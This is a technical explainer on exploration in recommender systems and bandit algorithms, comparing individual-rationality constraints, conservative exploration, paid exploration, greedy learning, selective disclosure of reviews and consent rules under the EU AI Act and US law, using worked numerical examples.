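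Bahar and colleagues give a larger example with four options, whose prior means are 20, 15, 10 and 5. The first is the default, and it turns out to be worth 6. The best plan is then a lottery between the second and fourth options, in which the balancing rule gives the fourth a 90% chance. In the run they describe, the lottery picks the second, which is worth 3. The next lottery is between the third and fourth options, and it picks the third, which is worth 7. This beats the default, so primary exploration ends. The system can now recommend the fourth option to each user with a chance of (7 − 6) / (7 − 5) = 1/2 until somebody tries it. The fourth turns out to be worth 2, so everyone after that gets the third. If the third option had been worth 6 or less, nobody would ever have tried the fourth.

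FEE comes close to the best that any system can do under lottery-level IR, and the gap per user shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows. To prove this, Bahar and colleagues compare FEE with a rival system that has access to an oracle that reveals the best option as soon as the rival finds something better than A. Even with this help, the rival cannot beat the score of FEE's plan. FEE itself reaches that score for everyone except the users it needs for exploration, who number at most K(H + 1) on average when there are K options.

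### When users can refuse

FEE fails if users think for themselves and know their place in line. A second user who hears "C" would infer that A is worth 2 and choose B. No redesign can fix this in the example. A is always worth at least 2 and C is worth only 1 on average, so no obedient system can get anyone to try C.

Bahar and colleagues therefore extend the earlier condition on A and B to every pair of options, so that the one with the higher mean must have some chance of being worth less than the other's mean. The example meets this condition if A is sometimes worth 0. Suppose A is worth 8 with probability 0.5, 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 4.8, so it is still the default. If A and B both turn out to be worth 0, C is the best choice given what the system knows, and a user who hears "C" can't rule out that this has happened.

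Their second algorithm, IC-FEE (IC stands for "incentive compatible"), uses this to satisfy the obedience constraint as well as lottery-level IR. The first user gets A. If A's value is below the prior mean of every other option, the system follows the greedy policy for as many of the next users as there are remaining options. Otherwise, it recommends A to them. It then hides one explorer in each later block of L users, as Mansour and colleagues do, and gives that person whatever FEE would recommend. Once FEE has finished exploring, everyone gets the best option found.

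The block must be long enough to hide the explorer. Suppose that, for each option, there is a probability of at least p that its prior mean exceeds the value of every other option by at least m. The block length is then

L = H / (m × p) + 1

rounded up to a whole number. A user who hears "C" may be the explorer, which has a probability of 1/L, and could then lose as much as H by following. Otherwise, the system has recommended C because C looks best, and in cases with a total probability of at least p the user gains at least m. Following is therefore worthwhile if (L − 1) × m × p is at least H, which gives the formula.

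In the modified example, A and B are both worth 0 with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and C's mean is then 1 higher than theirs. With H = 12, the block length is 12 / 0.06 + 1 = 201. FEE needs only a few explorers here, but finding them takes several hundred users.

Unlike the method of Mansour and colleagues, IC-FEE does not always give the other people in a block the best-looking option. It gives them all A until another option has proved better. If A is worth 2, the system recommends A to two hundred people in a block even though B looks twice as good. It does this, again, to protect the order of trials, because recommending B openly would use B up before the system could pair it with C. IR permits this because these users get what they would have got alone. They also have reason to accept the recommendation, because "A" more often means that A is worth 8.

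As with two options, the system doesn't need to do any of this hiding if users have no idea of their place in line and there are enough of them. The number of users that Bahar and colleagues prove is enough for FEE comes to about 3.2 million in the modified example. They also give an obedient version of option-level IR, which is much simpler to plan. After learning A's value, the system drops every option with a lower mean and has one user per block try the rest.

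### A simpler rule for options that can be ranked

The planning in FEE becomes slow when there are many options. *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* gives a short rule that replaces it in a common special case, and Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order*, extend the rule to users who can refuse. (Ben-Porat lists the 2025 paper under another title, *Near-Linear MIR Algorithms for Stochastically-Ordered Priors*.)

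In this setting the default option is always worth 0, and the other options can be worth more or less. The rule pairs any untried option that has a positive mean with the untried option whose negative mean is closest to zero. It then picks between the two by a lottery, weighted so that its mean is exactly zero. When no untried options with negative means are left, the rule recommends the remaining positive ones outright. If the positive ones run out first, the lotteries stop. If any option has proved better than the default by then, the system uses it to get the rest tried, as in FEE's second phase. Otherwise, it recommends the default from then on.

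Both papers use an example with four options whose values follow normal distributions with a variance of 1 and means of 2, 1, −1 and −2. If a system recommends the first option and then the second, each step satisfies even option-level IR. But if both turn out worse than the default, the system can never try the other two. The rule instead starts with a lottery that picks the first option with probability 1/3 and the third with probability 2/3.

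Bahar and colleagues prove that the choice of pairs does not affect the chance of getting through all the options without the help of a good result, as long as each lottery balances an option with a positive mean against one with a negative mean. Here that chance is 1/2. If the system starts with the first and third options, it draws the third with probability 2/3 and then has a 2/3 chance of getting through the rest, or draws the first with probability 1/3 and then has a 1/6 chance, so the total is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/2. If it starts with the second and fourth, the chance is 1/3 × 5/6 + 2/3 × 1/3, which is also 1/2.

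The choice of pairs therefore affects only which options remain untried if the lotteries stop early. The rule gives priority to the highest mean, which is right if the options with negative means are *stochastically ordered*, meaning that of any two, one is at least as likely as the other to exceed any given value. Options with normal distributions and equal variances satisfy this condition, as do options that either succeed or fail with the same two payoffs.

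Without the condition, the rule can go wrong. An option with a very low mean might have a small chance of an enormous value, like a more extreme C. Bahar and colleagues point out that three things then pull in different directions: how cheaply the system can include an option in a lottery, how likely the option is to prove better than the default and so open the way to all the others, and how much it could be worth. They conjecture that the system should give priority to the option with the highest value of

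Pr[the option is worth more than 0] × E[value of the best option | the option is worth more than 0] / |mean of the option|

where the best option is the best of those not yet tried. They have proved this only for some small cases.

The obedient version in the 2025 paper hides explorers in blocks, as IC-FEE does, but it can't use a default option with a known value. The first user would accept only the option with the highest mean. The second user knows that this is the only option anyone has tried, and so would respond to any new recommendation by choosing the option with the second-highest mean. Users therefore try the options with positive means one at a time, and if these all prove worse than the default, the system has nothing to pair with the remaining options. It could explore those only by sometimes recommending an option that it already knows to be worse than the default, which Bahar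 and colleagues rule out. They assume instead that the default has the highest mean and an uncertain value. The system then learns the default's value from the first user, and later users don't know it.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these algorithms rely on fixed values. If rewards are noisy, a restaurant that pleased one diner may just have had a good night. A system that used that one result to justify sending other diners to doubtful places might be giving them less than the default. Bahar and colleagues suggest extending the definitions to noisy rewards by either applying the conditions to the system's updated estimates or requiring them to hold with high probability. The algorithms are harder to extend, and the 2025 paper still lists the noisy case as future work. Values that change over time might help, because a default that has recently become worse leaves more room for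 exploration.

The system must also know the prior, and the options' values must be independent. The prior matters here because IR is judged by the system's beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the chance that C is worth 12 is really 1/24, not the 1/12 the system assumes. C's mean is then 0.5. The lottery with odds of 1/3 and 2/3 still satisfies IR under the system's prior, but it gives users about 1.67 on average, less than the 2 they would get from A. A company that wanted more exploration would also have a motive to be optimistic about untried options.

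Ramalingam and colleagues have since shown how a system can give users reason to follow its advice without knowing their prior beliefs. Users can disagree with one another, and rewards need not follow any fixed random process. But they do not guarantee that each recommendation is at least as good as the default given what the system knows.

Finally, the guarantee covers only averages. A lottery between B and C can have the same mean as A but be far riskier, since A always gives 2 and the lottery usually gives 0. Someone choosing a medical treatment or a pension might reasonably prefer A. Both follow-up papers note that the system could apply the condition to a function of the reward that gives bad outcomes extra weight. They add that the simple rule still works if this function ranks the options in the same order. In the example, such a function would reduce the permitted chance of C, and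 strong enough risk aversion would rule out B as well.

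## The view that users need protection only as a group

Replacing a working recommendation system with one that learns may bring better recommendations in the end, but the new system will make bad ones while it learns. Wu and colleagues describe a fictional company, Zonlex, whose manager wants to try new versions of its website but can never afford to be more than 10% short of the revenue the current version would have brought in. Standard bandit algorithms explore most at the start, so they could break this limit before learning anything useful.

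Wu and colleagues therefore propose *conservative exploration*, which limits the total loss so far, whereas individual rationality limits the loss on each recommendation.

### The constraint

The default option is now whatever the old system would have recommended. Write μ₀ for its expected reward, and let the operator choose a fraction α that it is willing to lose. After every user t, the system must satisfy

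total expected reward of the first t recommendations ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

with high probability. The left side uses the true mean of each recommended option, so one user's good or bad luck does not count. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the system's surplus, which Wu and colleagues call its budget. Each recommendation of the default adds αμ₀ to the surplus, and any option worth less than (1 − α)μ₀ reduces it.

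### Earning a surplus and spending it

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), does the following for each user:

1. It uses the results so far to calculate a range that very probably contains each option's true value. The range narrows as more users try the option. For an untried option, the bottom of the range is zero.
2. It proposes the option whose range reaches highest.
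3. It assumes that this option, and every other option it has recommended apart from the default, is worth only the bottom of its range. If the constraint would still hold, it recommends the proposed option.
4. Otherwise it recommends the default.

The second step is optimistic, which makes the system explore, and the third is pessimistic, which keeps the promise.

Suppose the system knows that A is worth 8, and the operator allows a shortfall of 5%. B might be worth 10, so the algorithm proposes B from the second user on. But B might also be worth 0, so the system must first build up enough surplus to cover that outcome. Each user who takes A adds 0.4 (5% of 8) to the surplus.

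| User | Recommendation | Reward | Total so far | 95% of A's total | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 8 | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | A | 8 | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| 19 | A | 8 | 152 | 144.4 | 7.6 |
| 20 | B, if worth 0 | 0 | 152 | 152 | 0 |
| 20 | B, if worth 10 | 10 | 162 | 152 | 10 |

The 20th user is the first who can try B. In general, an option that might be worthless can't be tried before user number 1/α. If B proves to be worth 10, everyone after that gets B and the constraint no longer matters. If rewards are noisy, a single bad result is weak evidence about B's value, and the system can run another equally risky trial about once every 20 users.

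A system that relied on the prior would count B as worth 4, so it could try B sooner, after nine users of A. Conservative exploration waits longer so that its guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong.

### What the caution costs

In the example, unconstrained exploration would have tried B on the second user. If the trial is delayed until the 20th, the 18 users in between lose 0.8 each on average, or 14.4 in total, however many people come later. With an allowed shortfall of 1%, the first trial would happen with the 100th user and the total loss would be 78.4.

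Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for noisy rewards. With n users, K alternatives to the default and rewards scaled to lie mostly between 0 and 1, regret is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L grows only slowly with n. An ordinary algorithm without the constraint would already have the first term, so the second is the price of the promise. It stays small because the algorithm soon drops bad options. The total loss it must cover is therefore limited, and since each use of the default earns αμ₀, so is the number of users who get the default just to build up a surplus.

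A simpler method would recommend the default until the surplus covered the worst loss an ordinary algorithm could cause over the whole planned period. This would multiply the regret by about 1/(αμ₀) instead of adding a separate amount to it. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in the worst case, even if only the final total has to meet the target.

Much of the caution in practice comes from poor estimates. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, simulated a version of Conservative UCB that checked the constraint against the true values. Its regret was almost the same as with no constraint, while the ordinary version, which relies on pessimistic estimates, did much worse. Their own algorithm estimates past performance from the sum of the rewards users received, where much of the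 noise cancels out. It also selects the most promising option that passes the safety test, whereas the earlier algorithms fall back on the default as soon as their first choice fails.

An operator could also check the total only occasionally. If Zonlex checked after every 100 users, the system could try B on the second user. Even if B were worth nothing, the total after 100 users would be 792, above the required 760. Less frequent checks let the system explore earlier, but the total can fall further between checks.

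### From single options to whole policies

A real company's old system usually recommends different things to different people. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, allow for this by assuming that a reward is a weighted sum of features describing the user and the option. The weights are unknown, but each result gives information about them, so the system can learn about one option from trials of another. Before exploring, it checks that the constraint would hold even under the worst weights that still fit the data. With d features and T users, regret is on the order of d√T log T, and caution adds an amount that does not grow with T. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2024), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, extend the approach to rewards that are not weighted sums.

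The problem becomes harder when a recommendation changes what can happen next. A confusing lesson in an educational game, for example, may leave a pupil unable to follow the next one, even if the game goes back to its old lessons. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) study this case in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm must predict how a whole policy will perform before trying it, and must allow for the old policy doing worse from the situation in which the new one leaves the user. Regret is still of the order of √T, but the system may have to run the old policy for up to about √T steps, whereas Kazerouni and colleagues needed only a fixed number. If the interaction is divided into episodes that each start afresh, the number of episodes that use the old policy grows only logarithmically. The version without episodes assumes that every situation remains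 reachable under any policy, which rules out permanent harm.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies systems that show people two items and ask which they prefer, as developers do when they fine-tune language models. Preferences are weaker information because they reveal only the difference between two items. A system that applied the safety test of Kazerouni and colleagues to them might therefore never become sure enough to explore. Deb and colleagues score each item by its chance of beating the best one available, and apply the constraint to the better item of each pair. When the surplus runs low, their algorithm shows the old system's item next to one it is still learning about. The better of the two is then at least as good as the old system's item, and the system still learns from the comparison.

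In simulations by Deb and colleagues that allowed a 5% shortfall, the unconstrained algorithm's total fell to 84% of the old system's on average and stayed below the 95% limit for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative algorithm's total never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times the unconstrained algorithm's. But when the surplus is large, both items in a pair may still be poor. Deb and colleagues leave open a stricter version in which every pair must meet the standard.

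The default's value may also be uncertain. Suppose a new option is identical to the default, but the system knows only that each is worth between 6 and 10. If the target is 95% of the default's value, a test that assumes the worst for the new option and the best for the default compares 6 with 9.5 and rejects the new option, even though an identical option meets the target. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this by estimating the difference between the two values directly. In one simulated setting, this reduced the share of rounds in which the system fell back on the default from 88% to 19%. Reassessing earlier choices with newer data reduced it to 0.5%. These gains depended on varied past data. When the records covered only the default, the direct estimate alone still left the share at 92%.

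### What an auditor can check

The group constraint is attractive mainly because it refers to results. An auditor checking individual rationality would have to know the beliefs behind each recommendation and whether they were reasonable. The group constraint requires no prior and allows for noise from the start, but it does require some assumptions about the noise and a good estimate of what the old system would have earned. Kazerouni and colleagues expect a company to have that estimate from its own records. Those records could become misleading if conditions change, and Cheng does not claim that the guarantee would still hold.

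Logs record the rewards users received, but the promise is about expected rewards. Garcelon and colleagues' paper on reinforcement learning explains that a system cannot guarantee the received total, because bad luck can lower it even under the best policy. Luck matters less as the number of users grows. Suppose the default is worth 8 on average and individual rewards typically vary by 3. After 100 users, the total typically varies by 30, nearly as much as the permitted shortfall of 40. After 10,000 users, it varies by 300 and the permitted shortfall is 4,000, so the auditor can tell a real breach from bad luck.

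A stronger guarantee is possible if the default always gives the same reward. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards received. With a fixed default reward and no negative rewards, the system can build up enough reward before each trial to cover the trial's worst result, as in the example with A and B.

*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) shows how to check a new reinforcement learning policy using logs that other policies produced. The method gives more weight to past interactions that the new policy would have made more likely and less to the others, then subtracts a margin for error before testing the constraint. This works only if the earlier policies behaved similarly enough to the new one for their logs to be informative.

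### The user who gets nothing

In the example, the 20th user may receive 0 where the old system would have given 8, and the promise still holds exactly. The other 19 gain nothing to make up for this, because they receive what A would have given them anyway. The surplus exists only because the operator set the target 5% lower.

Adding up the rewards makes sense for Zonlex because all the revenue goes to one company, which can cover a bad day with several good ones. Users' rewards go to different people, so nobody receives the total that the constraint protects. This is the strongest objection to applying a rule designed for a company's revenue to users' rewards.

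A defender could reply that any of the first 20 users might have been the one to try B. If they arrive in random order, each has a 1 in 20 chance of losing 8, which is an expected loss of 0.4, or 5%. The true risk is smaller because B may be good, in which case every later user gains. This argument is reasonable if chance decides who explores. But a system with data on its users' characteristics may keep exploring on the same kind of person, as in the example by Baek and Farias where one group does all the testing, and a total over all users would not show this.

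The number of people who lose can also keep growing. After a million users, a 5% allowance would let 50,000 people receive nothing. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) gives a tighter guarantee, under which the total expected loss compared with the old policy grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The average expected loss per user then shrinks towards zero, but the guarantee still does not limit how much any one user can lose.

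One remedy is to apply the percentage to every round. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) proposes this for cases such as clinical trials, where the aim is to avoid harm to "any single patient's health". With a minimum of 7.6 for each user, the system could never recommend B alone. It can still learn if it can combine options, as an investment adviser might put 95% of a client's money in A and 5% in B. If returns add up in proportion, the client gets at least 7.6, and a result of 8.1 instead of 7.6 shows that B is worth 10. The paper's algorithm mixes the old choice with a random one in this way, and regret still grows only slightly faster than √T. The method doesn't work for options that can't be combined, such as two roads a driver must choose between.

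### A total for each person

The constraint applies to the total over all rounds, and the mathematics is the same if one person uses the system repeatedly and receives that whole total. An operator could therefore keep a separate total for each user and promise that none of them will ever be more than 5% behind what the default would have given them.

Under this rule, a person can try B on their 20th visit at the earliest. At worst, their total is then 152 instead of 160, which is proportionally a much smaller sacrifice than losing everything on a single visit. The trial may even be in the person's own interest, because the expected gains from five later visits are enough to make up for it. But the rule counts past visits, and someone who leaves after the 20th never gets those gains.

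The system can still share what it learns, so only one person has to try B if its value is fixed. The main drawback is delay. If a thousand people take turns, nobody reaches a 20th visit until round 19,001, whereas a group total would allow the first trial in round 20. If B needs many trials because rewards are noisy, the difference gradually disappears, because both rules allow a thousand trials in all by the time everyone has visited 20 times. People who visit fewer than 20 times never have to take that risk, and the most frequent users take it first.

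Protecting users as a group works well if the options have the same value for everyone, because the same estimates protect each person's total. If tastes differ, the system needs separate estimates for different people, which takes more data. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) studies several agents whose rewards differ, but sets a minimum only for their average reward, so one agent can do badly in every round if the others do well.

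If α is zero, the system guarantees that no returning user is ever worse off in total than they would have been alone. The default then adds no surplus, so the system can explore only when gains it has already given that user would offset the possible loss. Suppose A is worth 2 and the system has found that B is worth 10. Each visit on which a user gets B puts them 8 ahead, enough to offset four trials of C even if C is worth 0. Option-level IR would never allow C here. But if A is worth 8 and nobody has tried B, users have no gains to offset a loss, and the system keeps choosing A, as the greedy policy does.

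The per-person promise is useful only if people come back, which depends on the kind of assistant. Someone who asks for advice once has no later visits to make up for a bad recommendation, so a promise about their total across visits is the same as a rule about that single recommendation.

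## The view that exploration needs consent, payment or no experiment at all

Under each of the promises so far, a user can explore without knowing it. If the assistant instead tells the second user that A is worth 8, that user has no selfish reason to try B. An assistant that does not explore in secret must therefore pay for the trial, find a volunteer, or learn from what people choose for their own benefit.

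### Paying for the trial

Peter Frazier, David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg studied payment in *Incentivizing exploration*. In their model everyone can see all earlier results, so the system has no private knowledge to use. It can offer users money to choose a particular option, and each user picks the option with the highest sum of expected reward and payment.

When A is worth 8, a payment of 4 makes B as attractive as A, and the gains of five later users cover the payment. An operator who treats the payment as a pure cost and also counts the reward the explorer gives up needs the gains of ten later users to cover both.

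The payment covers the explorer's expected loss, but not every possible loss. If B turns out to be worth 0, which happens 60% of the time, the explorer ends up with only the payment of 4, half of what A would have given. The operator could instead promise to make up any shortfall, paying 8 if B is worth 0 and nothing if it is worth 10. This costs 4.8 on average and leaves no explorer worse off, but the explorer could lie about the result to collect the money.

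Payment also works where hidden exploration is impossible, as in the earlier example where A was worth either 5.5 or 4.5. A payment of 1.5 is enough even in the harder case, and a single later user gains 1.8 on average from the result. Schiffer and Sellke (2025), in *Geometry Meets Incentives*, write that when options have many features, the number of users an obedient system needs just to collect its first data may grow exponentially with the number of features. They note that payments could avoid this, where regulation and ethics allow them.

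How much money does a system need in general? Frazier and colleagues assume that rewards and payments count for less the later they come, by a factor γ per round. Let OPT be the total reward of a system that could choose for its users. If it spends at most a share b of OPT on payments, it can guarantee a share ρ of OPT on every possible problem when

√b + √(1 − ρ) > √γ

and it can't when the left side is smaller than the right. With γ = 0.99, this gives the following.

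| Guaranteed share of OPT | Payments needed, as a share of OPT |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 90% | 46% |
| 100% | 99% |

These figures are for the worst possible problems. In the example with A and B, the greedy policy gets 6.6 out of 7.0 without paying anybody.

The policy behind the formula pays only some users, chosen at random, to do what an ideal exploring policy would do, and leaves the others to choose for themselves. Let M be the expected reward of the option that looks best and O that of the option the ideal policy would pick. If the system pays half of its users, its average return per user after payments is

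½M + ½O − ½(M − O) = O

so the users who choose freely earn back what the payments cost. Steele (2015), in *Incentives encourage greater exploration, research finds*, gives the same explanation in words. The price is delay, because the ideal policy advances only when someone is paid to follow it.

### Who takes the money

A payment of 4 is just enough to persuade someone who values one unit of money as much as one unit of reward. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) lets the value of money vary from person to person. Someone who values money twice as highly will try B for 2, and someone who values it half as highly needs 8. In the paper's example of an online camera shop, a professional photographer is less willing than an amateur to accept a worse camera for a discount.

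Han and colleagues prove that learning more about how each person values money never worsens the system's guarantee and can improve it. They suggest a shop could partly infer this from past searches and purchases. An operator who wants cheap trials therefore has a reason to profile its users and make its offers to those who most need the money. Unlike the explorers in a hidden scheme, these people know what they are agreeing to, but the risk still falls mainly on the poor.

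Payment requires the system to see what the user chose. Han and colleagues give the example of a funding agency that can't tell whether a scientist pursued an ambitious plan or got the result by chance. They show that if payments can depend only on the result, the agency cannot get people to choose the best options.

Payment may also distort the results, since a diner who got a discount may rate the meal more kindly. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) models this bias as an unknown amount that is added to the true reward, grows with the payment and cannot be separated out by the system. *Incentivized Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandits under Reward Drift* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves that three standard algorithms still learn well despite such a bias. Regret and total payments both grow only logarithmically with the number of users, so the average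 payment per user shrinks towards zero.

### Relying on differences between users

An assistant can also avoid deliberate experiments altogether. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* that this appeals because it can seem repugnant to harm someone today for the possible benefit of hypothetical people later, for example by giving a patient a drug that looks inferior on the evidence so far. The greedy policy, which always picks the option that currently looks best, avoids this. But it often settles on an inferior option and stops learning, so the question is when differences between users can keep it learning.

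Bastani and Bayati assume that an option's reward is a weighted sum of the user's characteristics, with unknown weights for each option. Their main condition, *covariate diversity*, requires each of the two options to look best for at least some fixed share of people, whatever the system's current estimates of the weights. Those people must also differ enough from one another for the system to estimate all the weights.

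Suppose that the side road's advantage over the motorway is θx, where x runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much a driver likes quiet roads. The system has to estimate θ. It sends drivers with a positive x down the side road if its estimate is positive, and those with a negative x if its estimate is negative. The other drivers take the motorway, so the system gets data on both roads while giving every driver the road that looks best for them.

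Now suppose the advantage is c + θx. If a few bad results lead the system to estimate that c is −3 and θ is 1, the side road looks worse for everyone and nobody takes it again. Covariate diversity rules out a constant like c. In the example with A and B, the advantage is only a constant, because each option has the same value for all users. The theorem therefore does not cover options that may look worse for everybody, which are the ones someone would have to make a sacrifice to test.

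With more than two options, or without covariate diversity, Bastani and Bayati can show only that the greedy policy succeeds with some probability. They therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts with the greedy policy and switches to an algorithm that explores if a statistical test indicates that its estimates aren't improving fast enough. Instead of switching, the operator could drop the neglected option or, on the view discussed here, ask for volunteers to try it.

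Kannan and colleagues assume less variation. In their model, an adversary may choose the characteristics that the system sees, but small random disturbances then alter them. If one set of weights applies to all the options, the greedy policy learns from the start, because a result from any option helps to estimate the same weights. The bound on its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of users, and each halving of the typical disturbance makes the bound four times as large.

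If each option has its own weights, the system first needs some results for every option. Otherwise, a badly underestimated option may never look best to anyone, and regret can then grow in proportion to the number of users. The number of initial results needed does not depend on how many users come later. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) also studies the greedy policy under random disturbances. Slivkins and colleagues count it among the proofs that the policy can learn at a near-optimal rate, but add that the policy may fail if people's characteristics vary in only a few directions.

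The greedy policy has done well in tests on real data. Bastani and Bayati cite a study of 524 public datasets in which it had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) also found that the greedy policy without payments did well on real data. On some artificial problems, however, algorithms that paid for exploration consistently beat it. An operator who knows little about its users can't be sure which kind of problem it has.

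Avoiding experiments can also harm people. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. If early results make some applicants look risky, a lender that doesn't experiment turns similar people away and never finds out whether it was wrong. Kannan and colleagues mention that researchers have blamed a lack of exploration for unfairness in predictive policing, where the police record crime where the algorithm sends them.

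### Showing users part of the record

Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018) argue that a system that relies on users following its recommendations has a weakness, because users must either trust that following the advice is their best choice or know the algorithm in detail and work through the probabilities. Their paper, *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*, proposes giving each user a set of past reviews and letting them decide.

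Publishing every review would bring back the greedy policy, so each user sees only some of them. Two rules prevent the system from slanting the selection:

1. The system decides before anyone arrives whose reviews each user will see, so it can't pick reviews for what they say.
2. Anyone who sees a person's review also sees everything that person saw.

Under the second rule, a user sees all the evidence that earlier diners acted on, so the user doesn't have to wonder what a diner who chose a strange restaurant knew. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the user can therefore take the reviews at face value, as if someone had fixed the earlier choices in advance.

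Exploration then happens by chance. Suppose that 60% of diners like restaurant A and 50% like restaurant B. Diners go by average ratings, treat an untried restaurant as if it were rated 50%, and choose A in a tie. The system puts the first 200 diners into 100 groups of two, and each diner sees only the reviews from their own group. The first diner in each group chooses A. In about 40 groups that diner has a bad meal, so the second diner tries B. The system collects about 160 reviews of A and 40 of B, which it shows to everyone who comes later.

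This method needs noisy rewards. If A always gave 8, the second member of every group would see the 8 and choose A again.

For a million users who reason in this way, the simplest version in the paper would use about 24,000 groups of two, or just under 5% of all users. Its regret grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the number of users, so it learns more slowly than the best algorithms. More elaborate versions add users who see the combined reviews of several groups. If one restaurant is clearly better, these users all choose it. If the two are close, chance makes A look better in some combinations and B in others, so these users keep testing both. With enough such layers, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of users, as it does for the best unrestricted algorithms, and every user sees a substantial part of the record.

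Nobody in this scheme receives a recommendation that the system believes is bad, but the system still withholds information. By the time the hundredth group arrives, the system may have well over a hundred reviews of A. The second diner in that group may see only one bad review and go to B, although the full record would have led them to A. Bahar and colleagues could raise the same objection to this as to hidden exploration. Immorlica and colleagues reply that the public can know the principle the system uses to select reviews, and that most users see most of the data.

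The method also has practical limits. Two friends may see different ratings for the same restaurant, so the paper suggests putting people who know each other in the same group. Strong initial beliefs are a bigger problem. In the paper's simulations, the method worked acceptably when a few reviews could change a user's mind, but its efficiency fell quickly as those beliefs became stronger. The model also suits low-stakes choices, such as films and restaurants, where one bad result matters little.

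### Asking first

The case for consent is that people should decide for themselves whether to make a sacrifice for others. Users also know things about their own situation that the system doesn't. A driver on the way to hospital can refuse to test an unknown road, while one with an hour to spare may not mind. Asking can therefore make exploration less harmful as well as more acceptable.

If the system asks the second user to try B after A has proved to be worth 8, it is asking that user to give up 4 on average for the benefit of others. It could instead ask people to agree to a rule in advance. Suppose 999 people sign up, knowing that A is worth 8, and the system picks one of them at random to try B before the others choose. Each person has a 1 in 999 chance of being picked and losing 4 on average, and otherwise gains 0.8. The expected gain from signing up is about 0.795, so the rule is in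 everyone's interest compared with never testing B.

People have a reason to refuse consent, because they can still use the result if they do. If the other 998 sign up, the last person gains 0.8 by staying out, which is slightly more than they would gain by joining. If everybody reasons this way, nobody signs up. People with some sense of fairness might not care about such a small difference. The operator could also share the results only with those who join, but consent becomes less free as people lose more by refusing.

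Users of a system that hides its exploration can't refuse the experiments and keep the rest of the service. Supporters might still say that these users have consented, because the standard model assumes that they know the rule and choose to follow the advice. But if the system marked its exploratory recommendations so that users could refuse only those, self-interested users would reject them.

The main scientific objection is that data from volunteers is biased, according to Mansour and colleagues. Suppose A is worth 8 to everyone, while B is worth 10 to the 20% of users who enjoy novelty and 3 to the rest. If only novelty-seekers volunteer, every recorded reward for B is 10, so the system recommends B to everyone. The average reward then falls from 8 to 4.4.

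This objection doesn't apply when an option has the same value for everyone, because one volunteer can then reveal it. It is weaker when the system records the relevant differences. Kannan and colleagues prove that the initial results their greedy policy needs can come from unrepresentative cases, provided that the cases vary a little at random and the weighted-sum formula is right. A fixed number of volunteers could then supply the first data, and the system could learn the rest without deliberate experiments. If the volunteers differ from other users in a way the system doesn't record, such as a taste for novelty, the bias remains.

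### What the law requires

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows companies to test certain high-risk AI systems on people in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law-enforcement tests. The company also needs an approved testing plan, and the test may last up to six months and be extended once for another six. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations.

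Article 61 requires that participants be told certain things before they agree, including the test's purpose, its expected length, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for a recommendation to be reversed or disregarded. They must also be told that they can refuse, or withdraw at any time, without being disadvantaged. Participants consent to the test as a whole, as in the advance agreement described above, and the article does not require a new request before each exploratory recommendation. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the date from which both articles apply.

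Article 60 covers only the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as screening job applicants, assessing students and scoring people's credit. It does not cover restaurant recommendations or code completion. It also applies only to tests before a product's launch, so it does not require consent when a system already on the market continues to explore.

In the United States, the main federal rules on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that participating federal agencies carry out or support. They define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The rules therefore usually don't cover a company that tests its own product with its own money. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for clinical studies of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them.

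An ethics board can waive consent even where the Common Rule applies. Among other conditions, the risk must be minimal, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. A low-stakes study of hidden exploration might qualify, since telling users which recommendations were tests would defeat the study's purpose.

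## Whose knowledge the promise depends on

Most of the promises described so far aim to leave users no worse off, or not much worse off, than if they had acted alone. They differ in whose knowledge they use to judge this and which cases they average together. The next table compares them on options A, B and C from the earlier examples, where A is worth 8 or 2, B has a mean of 4 and C has a mean of 1. The last three columns show whether a system that keeps the promise may recommend an untried option.

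| Promise | Judged by | Averaged over | B when A is worth 2 | B when A is worth 8 | C when A is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised outcome | The reward the user receives | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Option-level IR | The system's knowledge | The option's possible values | Yes | No | No |
| Lottery-level IR | The system's knowledge | Those values and the draw | Yes | No | In a lottery |
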